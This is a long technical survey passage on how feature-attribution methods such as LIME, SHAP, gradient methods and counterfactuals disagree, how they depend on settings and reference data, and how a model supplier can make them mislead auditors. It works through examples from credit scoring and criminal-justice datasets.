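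Bordt and colleagues give an example of such a conflict, in which a model made of decision trees classified the income of one person in the 1994 census data. They explained the prediction with LIME, two versions of SHAP, and DiCE, which here derives attributions from counterfactual explanations. SHAP's standard algorithm for trees gave age a large share of the attribution, while DiCE gave the largest share to capital gains. Charts for the first six people in the test set show similar conflicts, but six people are too few to show how common the problem is. The averages reported by Krishna and colleagues are better evidence of its frequency.

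### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed each of 25 researchers, data scientists and engineers five pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants. In 68 percent of responses, participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The conflicts may have been milder than usual because, according to an appendix, the team picked the defendant on whom each pair of methods gave the most correlated explanations. According to the main text, however, the team chose the cases to show various levels of agreement.

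When participants saw a disagreement, they had to say which explanation they would rely on. In 38 percent of cases they answered "it depends". Otherwise, they picked KernelSHAP in about two-thirds of the conflicts involving it, and gradient × input in 7 percent of those involving it. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. In 23 percent of cases, they said LIME and SHAP were better suited to tabular data.

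Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky when the aim is to find faults. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier was valuable because nobody expected the word "Posting" to matter, and a developer who preferred the more intuitive of two explanations might have discarded this one.

For each method, the study's introduction gave participants only a one-line description and a link to its paper, and said they didn't need to understand more than that. One participant did point out that the two methods had different interpretations, and that the choice between them depended on whether one wanted to compare with a baseline person or to see the model's local behaviour.

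Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb to resolve them, five described no way to do so, and two would measure which explanation was more faithful. Krishna and colleagues report that 86 percent of responses showed either arbitrary rules or no solution, but that is only 12 people, so the figure illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

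### Different neighbourhoods and different units

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer an account of why the methods disagree. They treat an explanation as a simple function g that approximates the model f around the input x₀:

g* = the g that minimizes E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ].

Here ξ is a random change to the input, and ℓ measures how badly g matches f after that change. The distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods fit this formula with a linear g. Other researchers object that Shapley values do not approximate f locally.

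| Method | Neighbourhood | What g must match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | input plus random noise that shrinks to zero | slopes of f |
| SmoothGrad | input plus random noise | slopes of f |
| C-LIME | input plus random noise | scores |
| Gradient × input | whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | slopes of f |
| Integrated gradients | whole input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | slopes of f |
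| Occlusion | features switched off one at a time | scores |
| LIME | random sets switched off, with less weight on distant ones | scores |
| KernelSHAP | random sets switched off, with Shapley weights | scores |

The formula doesn't cover every method. DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation fall outside it.

A linear model shows how much correct explanations can differ. Suppose a bank scores applicants with f = 2·x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is years in the current job and x₂ is income in tens of thousands of pounds. An applicant who has been in her job for one year and earns £50,000 scores 2 + 5 = 7. On average, past borrowers had been in their jobs for three years and earned £50,000.

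| Method | Job | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients from zero | 2 | 5 |
| Interventional SHAP, against past borrowers | −4 | 0 |

The first row ranks time in the job highest because each extra year adds 2 points. The second ranks income highest because it supplies 5 of her 7 points. In the third, only time in the job counts, and its sign is negative because her short time there leaves her 4 points below the average borrower. All three rows are correct, but a data scientist who compared only order and sign, as most of those interviewed did, would report a serious disagreement, even though the model is simple enough to check by hand.

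The same arithmetic explains a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found in the data on defendants. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Han and colleagues show that, for a linear model, methods that add noise return the coefficients, while methods that scale the input or switch features off return the coefficients multiplied by the feature values. They confirmed this with a linear regression that predicted countries' life expectancy. The methods fell into the same two groups in a neural network trained on the same data.

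For nonlinear models, Han and colleagues prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any allowed explanation g can achieve over all inputs. If an explanation g* is accurate over one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least d. Since no g has a worst-case error below d, g* must err by at least d at some input, so its worst error is at least d in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

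For f = x² with x between 0 and 2, the best straight line, 2x − 0.5, is never off by more than 0.5. The gradient at x = 1 gives the line 2x − 1, which is almost exact near 1 but off by 1 at 0 and at 2. The theorem rules out a linear explanation that is accurate everywhere when the model is curved, but it doesn't show that the neighbourhood where the explanation fails matters to anyone. For a linear model, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out, yet the three rows in the bank example still differ. So some disagreement comes from the units in which methods report their results, and no choice of neighbourhood would remove it.

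The theorem also bears on the plan to settle conflicts by measuring faithfulness, because the choice of test largely determines which method does best. Han and colleagues disturbed the features that each method ranked lowest, assuming that changes to unimportant features should hardly affect the prediction. When they set the features to zero, the methods that switch features off or scale the input did best, including LIME and KernelSHAP. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

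Han and colleagues recommend choosing methods that recover the model when the model is simple enough to be its own explanation. For continuous features, this favours gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME. Methods that switch features off can miss a great deal. For example, sin(πx) is zero at both x = 1 and x = 0, so switching x off at 1 changes nothing, although the function is steep at that point. The recommendation suits someone who wants to know the coefficients, but it is less suitable for the refused applicant if she wants to know what set her apart from successful borrowers, because the coefficients are the same for everyone.

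### More than one SHAP value

Users who choose SHAP must still choose among several versions. Janzing and colleagues give a simple example. The model is f = x₁, so it does not use x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁. Both are 0 or both are 1, with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the two standard value functions are as follows.

| What is known | Interventional v | Observational v |
|---|---|---|
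| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the third row, because only the observational version infers x₁ from x₂. In the interventional version, x₁ therefore contributes 0.5 in either order and x₂ contributes nothing, giving (0.5, 0). In the observational version, whichever feature comes first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives (0.25, 0.25).

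Another version fills in missing features from a single baseline input instead of averaging over a dataset. The attributions are then (1, 0) with the baseline (0, 0), and (0, 0) with the baseline (1, 1). *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁, only one order remains, and the observational value function gives (0, 0.5), so all the credit goes to x₂, which the model never uses.

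Explanations of the same prediction can also differ because they explain different outputs of the model. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that a logistic regression yields log-odds, a probability and a decision, and that each can have its own Shapley values. A model that is a sum of feature effects on the log-odds scale has interactions between features on the probability scale, because the probability is a nonlinear function of that sum.

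*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) concludes that the uniqueness theorem for the Shapley formula is meaningless because there are so many versions of the Shapley value. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the theorem to show that a particular SHAP value is the right one, but the theorem still holds for any given value function.

### The dispute over the value function

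Sundararajan and Najmi object to the observational version because it gives credit to features that the model doesn't use. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Observational SHAP gave non-zero values to the other seven. They warn that in a fairness analysis, such a result could convince people that a model relies on a forbidden feature when it does not.

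They also found that the observational version can give every feature equal credit when data are sparse, whatever the model does. Suppose each of the applicant's values, such as her exact income, occurs only in her own record. Learning any one of them then identifies her, so the expected score becomes her actual score. The first feature in each order therefore gets the whole difference, and since each feature comes first equally often, all get the same share. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to produce this result. Analysts can instead average over patients with similar values, but the attributions then depend on how similar the patients must be.

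Janzing and colleagues reach the same preference by a causal argument. They argue that to find out what x₁ does to the output, one should set x₁ and leave the other inputs alone. The interventional version follows this principle by setting some inputs and drawing the rest from their usual joint distribution. Observing x₁ instead changes what one expects of the features associated with it, so their influence is mixed with that of x₁. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's original definition was wrong, and the approximation they adopted for convenience was right.

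The two papers disagree about what else to require. Sundararajan and Najmi consider f = x₁ + x₂, where each feature is independently 1 or 2. If x₁ is 2 for 90 percent of people and x₂ is 2 for half of them, the SHAP values at the input (2, 2) are 0.1 and 0.5. They regard this as a failure of symmetry, because the model treats the two features alike and both equal 2. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value should get more credit because it moves the prediction further from the average. Their reply is convincing if the aim is to explain a departure from the average. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to compare the input with one explicit baseline. This restores symmetry when the two baseline values are also equal, but someone has to choose the baseline.

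*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) raises a different objection to the interventional version, that it leaves out how changing one feature may change another in the real world. Janzing and colleagues left this out on purpose, because they intervene only on the entries the algorithm receives. Changing "years in job" on the form doesn't change the income entry, but staying in the job for years may raise the applicant's actual income. The first change shows how the bank's formula works, while the second is closer to what the applicant needs to know if she plans to apply again.

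*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen et al., 2020) argues that the right choice between interventional and observational SHAP depends on the application. The duplicated feature supports this view. If the question is whether the formula uses x₂, the attribution should be zero, and the observational 0.25 would be misleading. But people with x₂ = 1 do get higher scores, and someone asking about that needs to know it. An auditor may want both answers. If a bank leaves ethnicity out of its model but uses postcodes that closely track it, interventional SHAP gives ethnicity exactly zero, while observational SHAP can reveal that the scores still vary with ethnicity. Sundararajan and Najmi's warning is sound when the question is what the formula uses, but the observational value can still be useful for finding out who gets higher scores.

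### The reference dataset

A SHAP user who has chosen a value function must still choose a reference dataset, the people with whom the applicant is compared. Bordt and colleagues constructed a population of two groups and explained the model's output for one member of the first group. Interventional SHAP gave nearly all the attribution to one feature when the reference dataset contained only the first group, and nearly all to the other feature when it contained both groups.

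The bank's linear score shows why. Its SHAP values depend on how far the applicant is from the reference average, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also sets out. Compared with all past borrowers, who averaged three years in the job and an income of £50,000, the applicant had values of −4 for the job and 0 for income. If she is compared only with borrowers in her own profession, who average, say, one year in the job and £90,000, her values become 0 for the job and −4 for income. The average score is 11 in both groups, so the total to be explained is the same, but all of it has moved from the job to income.

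Both results are valid because they compare the applicant with different groups. She falls short of borrowers in general because of her time in the job, and of others in her profession because of her income. Janzing and colleagues note that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying what the input should have been instead. A chart that omits the reference group doesn't show what the applicant is being compared with. The bank usually chooses that group, and the refused applicant may never learn which one it chose.

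### Errors or different questions?

Disagreement may mean that at least some of the methods are wrong. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may produce "differently false explanations". In their data, disagreement was similar or stronger for neural networks than for logistic regression, which fits this suggestion. Explanation methods do make errors. LIME's linear fit can describe a model badly, and Guided Backpropagation's output depends very little on what a network has learned.

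Disagreement by itself is poor evidence of error, because methods can disagree even when every number is correct. Agreement is also weak evidence of correctness, because methods can share a flaw. LIME and KernelSHAP both explain an image by switching off patches, so if the altered pictures distort one method's explanation, they are likely to distort the other's as well. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. That might spare users some confusion, but the agreement would come from changing the model and wouldn't show that either explanation gives users the information they wanted.

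The alternative reading is that the methods measure different things and users haven't been told what each one measures. This accounts better for the evidence as a whole, including the two groups of gradient methods and the conflicting SHAP values for f = x₁. Bordt and colleagues anticipate the objection that one shouldn't compare methods that measure different aspects of a model, and reply that this is exactly their point. A method may also measure something that users don't need. Gradient × input, applied to a person's age in years, in effect uses an age of zero as its baseline, and few lenders need to compare an applicant with someone of that age.

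Counterfactual explanations can differ without contradicting one another. A higher income might reverse a credit decision, and so might a smaller loan. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German credit data. Anyone who can query the model can check each one by entering the changed application. The difficulty is choosing which to show, and Bordt and colleagues see no principled way to do so.

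Sarpong and Commey call the question of which attribution is correct "usually ill-posed", much as Bordt and colleagues do, but it is ill-posed only while it is vague. If a user asks how many points the applicant lost relative to the average past borrower because of her time in the job, −4 is correct and 2 is wrong. Han and colleagues make a corresponding point about approximation, that the best explanation follows once someone has specified the neighbourhood and the measure of error.

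Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend that researchers report the value function, the reference and the other choices behind an attribution. This would help the practitioners Krishna and colleagues interviewed. They knew that the numbers from different methods weren't comparable, but still expected the methods to rank the features in the same order. The bank's two-feature score shows that the order isn't comparable either, which is one reason to check what each number means before relying on it.

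## Can the supplier of a model make its explanations mislead?

Bordt and colleagues call a situation adversarial when the supplier of an explanation and its recipient want different things. For example, a bank that wants its decisions to look fair has a reason to prefer some explanations to others, while an applicant it refused may hope to contest the decision. Developers debugging their own model are in a cooperative situation, because they gain nothing by misleading themselves.

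LIME and interventional SHAP both query the model on artificial inputs of a kind that doesn't occur in real data (off-data inputs). The model's scores for these inputs affect the explanation, but no real decision depends on them. This weakness matters most in adversarial situations.

### Scores that affect only the explanation

The duplicated features from earlier, x₁ and x₂, are equally often both 0 or both 1. For each real person, the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ give the same score, but their interventional SHAP values for the input (1, 1) are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5).

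To see where the difference comes from, take any model that scores 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), and let its scores at the off-data inputs be a at (1, 0) and b at (0, 1). With nothing known, the average score is 0.5. Knowing that x₁ = 1 gives (1 + a)/2, because the method pairs it with x₂ = 1 half the time and with x₂ = 0 the other half. Knowing that x₂ = 1 gives (1 + b)/2. Averaging over the two orders gives

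φ₁ = (1 + a − b)/4 and φ₂ = (1 − a + b)/4.

For f, a is 1 and b is 0, while for g, a is 0 and b is 1. If scores can take any value from 0 to 1, φ₁ can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and φ₂ makes up the rest. Test accuracy does not depend on a or b, because no test case has the inputs that produce them.

This can distort an explanation even if nobody intends it to. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) points out that a model can match the true function perfectly on real data and still have very different SHAP values. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical image classifier that tends to answer "dog" whenever many random pixels are black. If SHAP blackens pixels to explain a photograph of a dog, the result will partly reflect that tendency.

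### How far the manipulation succeeded

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested whether a supplier could exploit this weakness to hide discrimination. They used three datasets, COMPAS (records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida), Communities and Crime (1,994 American communities) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). For each, they started with a rule that based its decisions only on race or, for German Credit, only on gender. They then tested models meant to make the same decisions on real cases while LIME and SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations. The table shows how often race or gender was no longer the top-ranked feature in explanations of held-out cases, and how often the model still made the same decision as the discriminatory rule.

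| Dataset | LIME: lost first place | LIME: same decision | SHAP: lost first place | SHAP: same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The deception worked almost completely against LIME. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.0, although race still determined the decision. Changing LIME's width σ over a wide range did not prevent the deception.

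SHAP held up better. With a second set of misleading models, race dropped from first place in only 67 percent of cases for COMPAS and 71 percent for Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the fixed total of the SHAP values, which tends to spread credit over several features. The SHAP results are also weaker evidence of misleading explanations because, as the last column shows, the model decides a quarter of communities differently from the race rule. It therefore depends less on race, and an explanation that gives race less credit is not entirely wrong.

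Models designed to mislead LIME had no effect on SHAP's explanations, so a supplier who doesn't know which method an auditor will use risks being caught. The experiments show that a harmless-looking explanation doesn't prove the model is harmless. They don't show how often companies try to mislead auditors this way.

A supplier can manipulate other kinds of explanation too. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) showed this for gradient explanations, and Slack and colleagues showed it for counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021).

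### Restricting explanations to realistic inputs

An obvious remedy is to evaluate the model only on realistic inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) takes this approach. The "data manifold" is the region where real data lie. The simplest way to stay on it is to use observational SHAP, which gives each of the duplicated features 0.25 whatever a and b are.

A method that evaluates a model only on real inputs can give credit to a feature the model never uses, which Sundararajan and Najmi objected to. When features are duplicated, no such method can avoid this. The models f and g give identical outputs on all real inputs, so the method must explain them identically, whichever of the two features the formula uses. The auditor has to choose between a method that a supplier can manipulate and one that does not show which features the formula uses.

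Observational SHAP is also hard to compute. One approach is to train a second model to predict the first model's score from only some of the features. Yeh and colleagues prove that if this second model minimises its error on the available records without restriction, it predicts the average score of the records that share the known values. This brings back the problem of every feature getting equal credit when data is sparse.

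Observational SHAP is not fully protected against manipulation either. Yeh and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and deliberately made it depend on sex. They then altered the network while keeping its predictions the same for over 99 percent of test cases. The alteration made the average attribution to sex negative under interventional SHAP and reduced it by more than half under two versions of observational SHAP.

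Rare inputs make this possible. Observational SHAP averages over the people who share the known values, however few they are. If one borrower in 10,000 has a certain combination of job and income, the model's scores for such borrowers completely determine the value of knowing that combination, although they hardly affect the bank's decisions overall. In one of the two observational results, however, Yeh and colleagues altered the second model, which computes the explanation, not the model under examination. An auditor who trains that second model herself would not face this problem.

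Yeh and colleagues propose to weight the model's score by how probable the input is:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) · p(x_S, x′_rest),

where x′ is a baseline input and p is the probability density of the data. Changes to the model at improbable inputs then have little effect, and in the census experiment the attribution to sex barely moved. The method, called JBshap, is also much cheaper to set up. On a set of photographs in 50 classes, estimating the density took 74 seconds, while training the second model for observational SHAP took 2,976.

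But JBshap explains the product of f and p, which can differ greatly from f. Taufiq and colleagues give an example with two independent standard normal features and the model f = exp(x₁²/2). The density p is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2), so multiplying it by f cancels x₁ and leaves exp(−x₂²/2). JBshap therefore gives no credit to x₁, the only feature the model uses, and all of it to x₂. An auditor checking whether a model uses race could not rely on JBshap.

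Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which fills in unknown features as interventional SHAP does, then discards the combinations that fall outside a chosen realistic region. Changes to the model outside that region therefore do not affect the explanation. They report that it is also less sensitive to correlations between features than other methods that stay close to the data.

ManifoldShap's values depend on where the region ends, so a supplier who draws the boundary can still influence them. Suppose the two nearly duplicate features differ for 1 percent of people, equally often in each direction. If the region includes those people, ManifoldShap gives (0.5, 0) for f = x₁, as interventional SHAP does, and the model's scores at (1, 0) and (0, 1) matter as much as before. If the region excludes them, ManifoldShap gives (0.25, 0.25). Observational SHAP needs no boundary and gives about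 (0.255, 0.245).

Other methods generate more realistic variations. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) reviews three that reduce the effect of the manipulation. Neighborhood SHAP compares a person only with similar people, but it is unclear how good its explanations are in other respects. CLIME, a version of LIME, needs an expert to specify which combinations are possible, and it works only with discrete data. EMaP chooses its variations to preserve the shape of the data.

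### Detecting anomalous behaviour

Carmichael and Scheirer themselves keep LIME and SHAP as they are and look for signs that the model treats artificial inputs differently from real ones. Their auditor can submit inputs and see decisions, but knows nothing about the model's internals. She collects realistic records of her own and obtains the model's decision on each. For any further input, she finds the 15 most similar records and computes

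s = d_other / (d_other + d_same).

d_same is the distance from the input to the farthest of those 15 records with the same decision, and d_other is the distance to the farthest with a different decision. If all 15 have the same decision as the input, s is 1. If none do, s is 0, which means the model's decision on the input differs from its decision on every similar real case.

The auditor then compares the scores of real records with the scores of inputs generated by LIME or SHAP. The difference, measured as the area between the two cumulative distributions, should be larger for a misleading model. Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on the same three datasets as Slack and colleagues.

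| Dataset | LIME: honest | LIME: misleading | SHAP: honest | SHAP: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For SHAP, any alarm threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 catches every misleading model without a false alarm. For LIME, the threshold must lie between 0.11 and 0.12 to do the same. That range is very narrow, given that the differences had standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02 over ten repetitions. An auditor with a new dataset won't know the right threshold in advance. The test models also followed simple rules, and a complicated model that isn't built to mislead might behave erratically enough away from real data to set off the alarm.

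The auditor can also use these scores to repair an explanation, by discarding artificial inputs with low scores and generating new ones until she has enough. Carmichael and Scheirer computed a rank correlation between the explanations and the features the models used on real cases. For LIME on COMPAS, the repair raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.30 for one misleading model and from 0.10 to 0.31 for another, compared with 0.31 for the honest model. Even the honest model's figure is low because that model used only one feature, which leaves the order of the others arbitrary. The repair only partly worked on Communities and Crime, where LIME still didn't rank race first for one of the misleading models, although the alarm did detect that model.

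The method worked almost as well with a tenth of the COMPAS records, which matters because realistic records can be expensive to collect. Queries may also cost money, and sending thousands at once could alert the supplier. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test suppliers who mislead only occasionally, and they cite evidence that such manipulation is hard to detect. They tested only the kind of misleading model that Slack and colleagues had used. A supplier who knew about the detection method might try to evade it, so these detection rates may not hold for long.

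### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each feature's LIME coefficient by its SHAP value, because the two methods fail differently. As misleading models become more effective, SHAP begins to fail earlier but gets worse gradually, while LIME works for longer and then fails abruptly. On COMPAS, the product worked for about as long as LIME and then declined gradually, as SHAP does.

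This is weak evidence of protection, because the misleading models in the test were designed to fool LIME or SHAP, not the product. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they did not check whether the product explains ordinary models as well as LIME or SHAP does.

The product also has no clear meaning. If debts have a LIME coefficient of −2 and a SHAP value of −12, the product is +24, so debts appear to count in the applicant's favour even though both methods count them against her. Chauhan and colleagues chose multiplication partly because they took SHAP values to lie between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative or larger than 1. If a supplier has driven the LIME coefficient for race to zero, the product is also zero, even when race still has a large SHAP value. This hides a conflict that an auditor would notice by reading the two explanations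 side by side.

### Why a supplier needs no trick

All these defences look for unusual behaviour in the model or try to make it harmless. Bordt and colleagues argue that a supplier can influence the explanation without such behaviour, simply by choosing among defensible methods, settings, models and reference datasets. They think a code review could expose some deliberate manipulation. It is much less clear how an examiner could object to the choice of one of two equally accurate models, or to reasonable settings.

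Suppose a bank's formula deducts points from women, and the bank explains a woman's refusal using only other women as the reference group. Gender then gets an interventional SHAP value of zero, because everyone in the comparison has lost the same points. The bank has not altered its model, and could say that it was comparing similar applicants. An applicant who isn't told the reference group cannot see the problem.

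Bordt and colleagues' examples show that such choices can change an explanation a great deal, but they do not show that every fault can be hidden with a defensible choice. If the bank decided by gender alone, comparing the applicant with other women would give every feature a value of zero, and even she could see that the bank had explained nothing.

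## What exactly does LIME measure?

LIME's user chooses the width, the bins for continuous features and the number of variations, so a bank could choose all three to suit itself. To judge those choices, an auditor needs to know what number LIME returns for given settings. Because LIME fits a weighted linear regression, the auditor can calculate that number exactly for a simple model, with enough variations that random sampling no longer matters. Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg did this calculation for tabular data, and Garreau and others later extended the analysis to text and images.

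### One continuous feature

The easiest case has a smooth model f, one continuous feature and no bins. Suppose LIME draws variations from a normal distribution centred on the input x₀, with standard deviation τ, and weights each by exp(−D²/2ν²). The width ν is the earlier σ divided by √2. Multiplying a normal curve by these weights gives a narrower normal curve with standard deviation s, where

1/s² = 1/τ² + 1/ν².

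With many variations, the weighted regression therefore gives the same line as an unweighted regression on variations with standard deviation s, which we call the effective width.

The slope of a regression line is the covariance of the feature and the score, divided by the variance of the feature. For a normal distribution, integration by parts shows that Cov(x, f(x)) = s²·E[f′(x)]. Dividing by the variance, s², leaves

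slope = E[f′(x)].

LIME's coefficient is then the average derivative of the model over the neighbourhood.

For example, the function f(x) = x³ − 3x decreases between x = −1 and x = 1 and increases on either side. Its derivative is 3x² − 3. When LIME explains the function at x = 0, the average of x² is s², so the average derivative, and therefore the fitted slope, is 3s² − 3.

| Effective width s | Fitted slope | Share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for |
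|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.25 | 93% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 9 | 46% |

The same model and input yield a negative effect, no effect or a positive effect, depending on how the variations are weighted. None of these results comes from sampling error, and an analyst who keeps the width fixed will get the same answer every time. If τ is 2, a width ν of about 0.52 gives the first row, 1.15 gives the second, and equal weights for all variations give the third.

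At s = 1 the slope is 0 because the falling and rising parts cancel, not because the model ignores x, and the last column shows that a line is useless there. The third row is more misleading, because the line fits moderately well but doesn't show that the score falls when x rises slightly from 0. A user who wants to know about small changes needs a small s, while one interested in large changes may prefer s = 9, if a straight line is useful to them at all.

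When there are several features and the variations spread equally in every direction, each coefficient is the model's average partial derivative with respect to its feature. SmoothGrad computes the same average by taking gradients at random points around the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* showed that SmoothGrad and C-LIME, the version of LIME without bins, agree in expectation. On a smooth model, any difference between the two methods at the same effective width therefore comes from sampling noise.

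C-LIME and SmoothGrad disagree when a model's output jumps. Suppose a bank awards one point for an income above some threshold, and an applicant is exactly at the threshold. C-LIME fits a slope of about 0.4/s, where s is the standard deviation of the perturbations. SmoothGrad averages gradients and gives zero, because the derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. A random forest's output changes only in such jumps, so C-LIME can describe it but SmoothGrad can't.

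### Bins and the vanishing feature

By default, LIME's standard software for tabular data sorts each continuous feature into quartile bins. For each variation, it records a 1 for every feature that falls in the same bin as the input's and a 0 for every feature that doesn't, then fits the linear model to these ones and zeros rather than the feature values. If the input's income falls in the bin from £40,000 to £60,000, the income coefficient therefore estimates how predictions differ between variations with incomes inside that range and variations with incomes outside it.

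Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the coefficients for a linear model, f = a₁x₁ + … + a_d·x_d + b. They assumed that the variations follow a normal distribution around the mean of the data, that the weights depend on the distance to the input as above, and that LIME neither selects features nor penalises large coefficients. As the number of variations grows, the coefficient of feature j approaches

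βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / [αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)].

Here αⱼ is the weighted share of variations that fall in the input's bin, and θⱼ depends on where the weighted variations are centred relative to the middle of that bin. The formula is equivalent to subtracting the feature's average value outside the bin from its average value inside, then multiplying the result by aⱼ.

Each LIME coefficient is thus proportional to the model's own, and a feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero. But the constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature. For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that the model ignored and a width of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. The model depends equally strongly on x₁ and x₂, but a reader of the explanation would think x₁ nearly three times as important. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against relying much on the size of the coefficients.

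The constant can also be zero. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that one of its four bins runs from 0 to about 0.67, and the input's value is 0.45. The weights pull the centre of the variations from 0 towards 0.45, more strongly at smaller widths. At a width of about 0.58, the centre is at the middle of the bin. The feature then has the same average inside the bin as outside, so its coefficient is zero however large aⱼ is. At smaller widths, the coefficient has the opposite sign to aⱼ. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect with f = 10x₁ − 10x₂. When they changed the width from 1 to 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ disappeared but the coefficient of x₁ did not.

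### What the default settings return

Their sequel, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), analyses the software's default sampling and weights. For each feature, LIME picks a bin at random and then a value within it, using a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. If k features land in a different bin from the input's, the variation gets the weight exp(−k/2ν²), however far away the values are. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the limit of many variations can be rearranged into a simple difference:

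βⱼ = (weighted average score when feature j is in the input's bin) − (weighted average score when it is in another bin).

The explanation is much less local than LIME's name suggests. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d) for d features. At that width, a variation that differs from the input in every bin still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51, compared with 1 for the closest variations. The coefficient is therefore close to a comparison between the applicant's bin and the rest of the population.

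Suppose a bank awards one point per £1,000 of income, and incomes are evenly spread from zero to £80,000. The table shows three applicants' LIME coefficients for income, with four bins and with five, alongside their interventional SHAP values for income.

| Income | LIME, four bins | LIME, five bins | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| £39,000 | −13.3 | 0 | −1 |
| £41,000 | 13.3 | 0 | 1 |
| £59,000 | 13.3 | 20 | 19 |

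With four bins, the applicant on £41,000 is in the £40,000 to £60,000 bin, which averages £50,000. The other three bins average £10,000, £30,000 and £70,000, for an overall average of about £36,700, and the difference gives her a coefficient of 13.3 points. The applicant on £59,000 gets the same coefficient, although she scores 18 points more. The applicant on £39,000 is just across the bin boundary and gets a coefficient with the opposite sign. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps may account for the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found between neighbouring inputs.

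With five bins, the middle one runs from £32,000 to £48,000 and has the same average as the other four together, so income drops out of two of the explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect in a linear model with ten features, where changing from four bins to five moved every coefficient close to zero. They object that a user shouldn't be able to erase a meaningful feature by changing the bins. Zero is the correct result for a comparison between middling incomes and all others, but it doesn't mean that income plays no part in the score.

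The sequel also corrects the earlier warning about widths. Under the default weights, no width can make a linear model's coefficient vanish. For each feature, all variations outside the input's bin lose the same fraction of their weight, whether they are one bin away or three, so the average outside the bin doesn't depend on the width. The same reasoning applies to any model that is a sum of functions of single features.

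The width also matters when features interact. In a score based on age and income, for example, being in the applicant's age bin might add 2 points for people in her income bin and deduct 2 points for everyone else. At the default width for two features, about 1.22, LIME gives her age a coefficient of −0.73. At a width of 0.5, the coefficient is 0.84, because more of the weight falls on people in her income bin. At her own income, her age adds 2 points, so the default coefficient has the wrong sign for anyone who wants to know how her age affected her score.

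Garreau and von Luxburg observed such a change of sign with a nonlinear model of wine quality. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that a slight change of width reversed the sign of 20 percent of LIME's coefficients on the German credit data. With the default bins and weights, a change of this kind that exceeds sampling noise indicates interactions between features, and a single number per feature then hides something the user may need to know. At very small widths, another possible cause is the software's penalty on large coefficients. The penalty is negligible at ordinary widths, but when few variations keep much weight, it pulls the coefficients towards zero.

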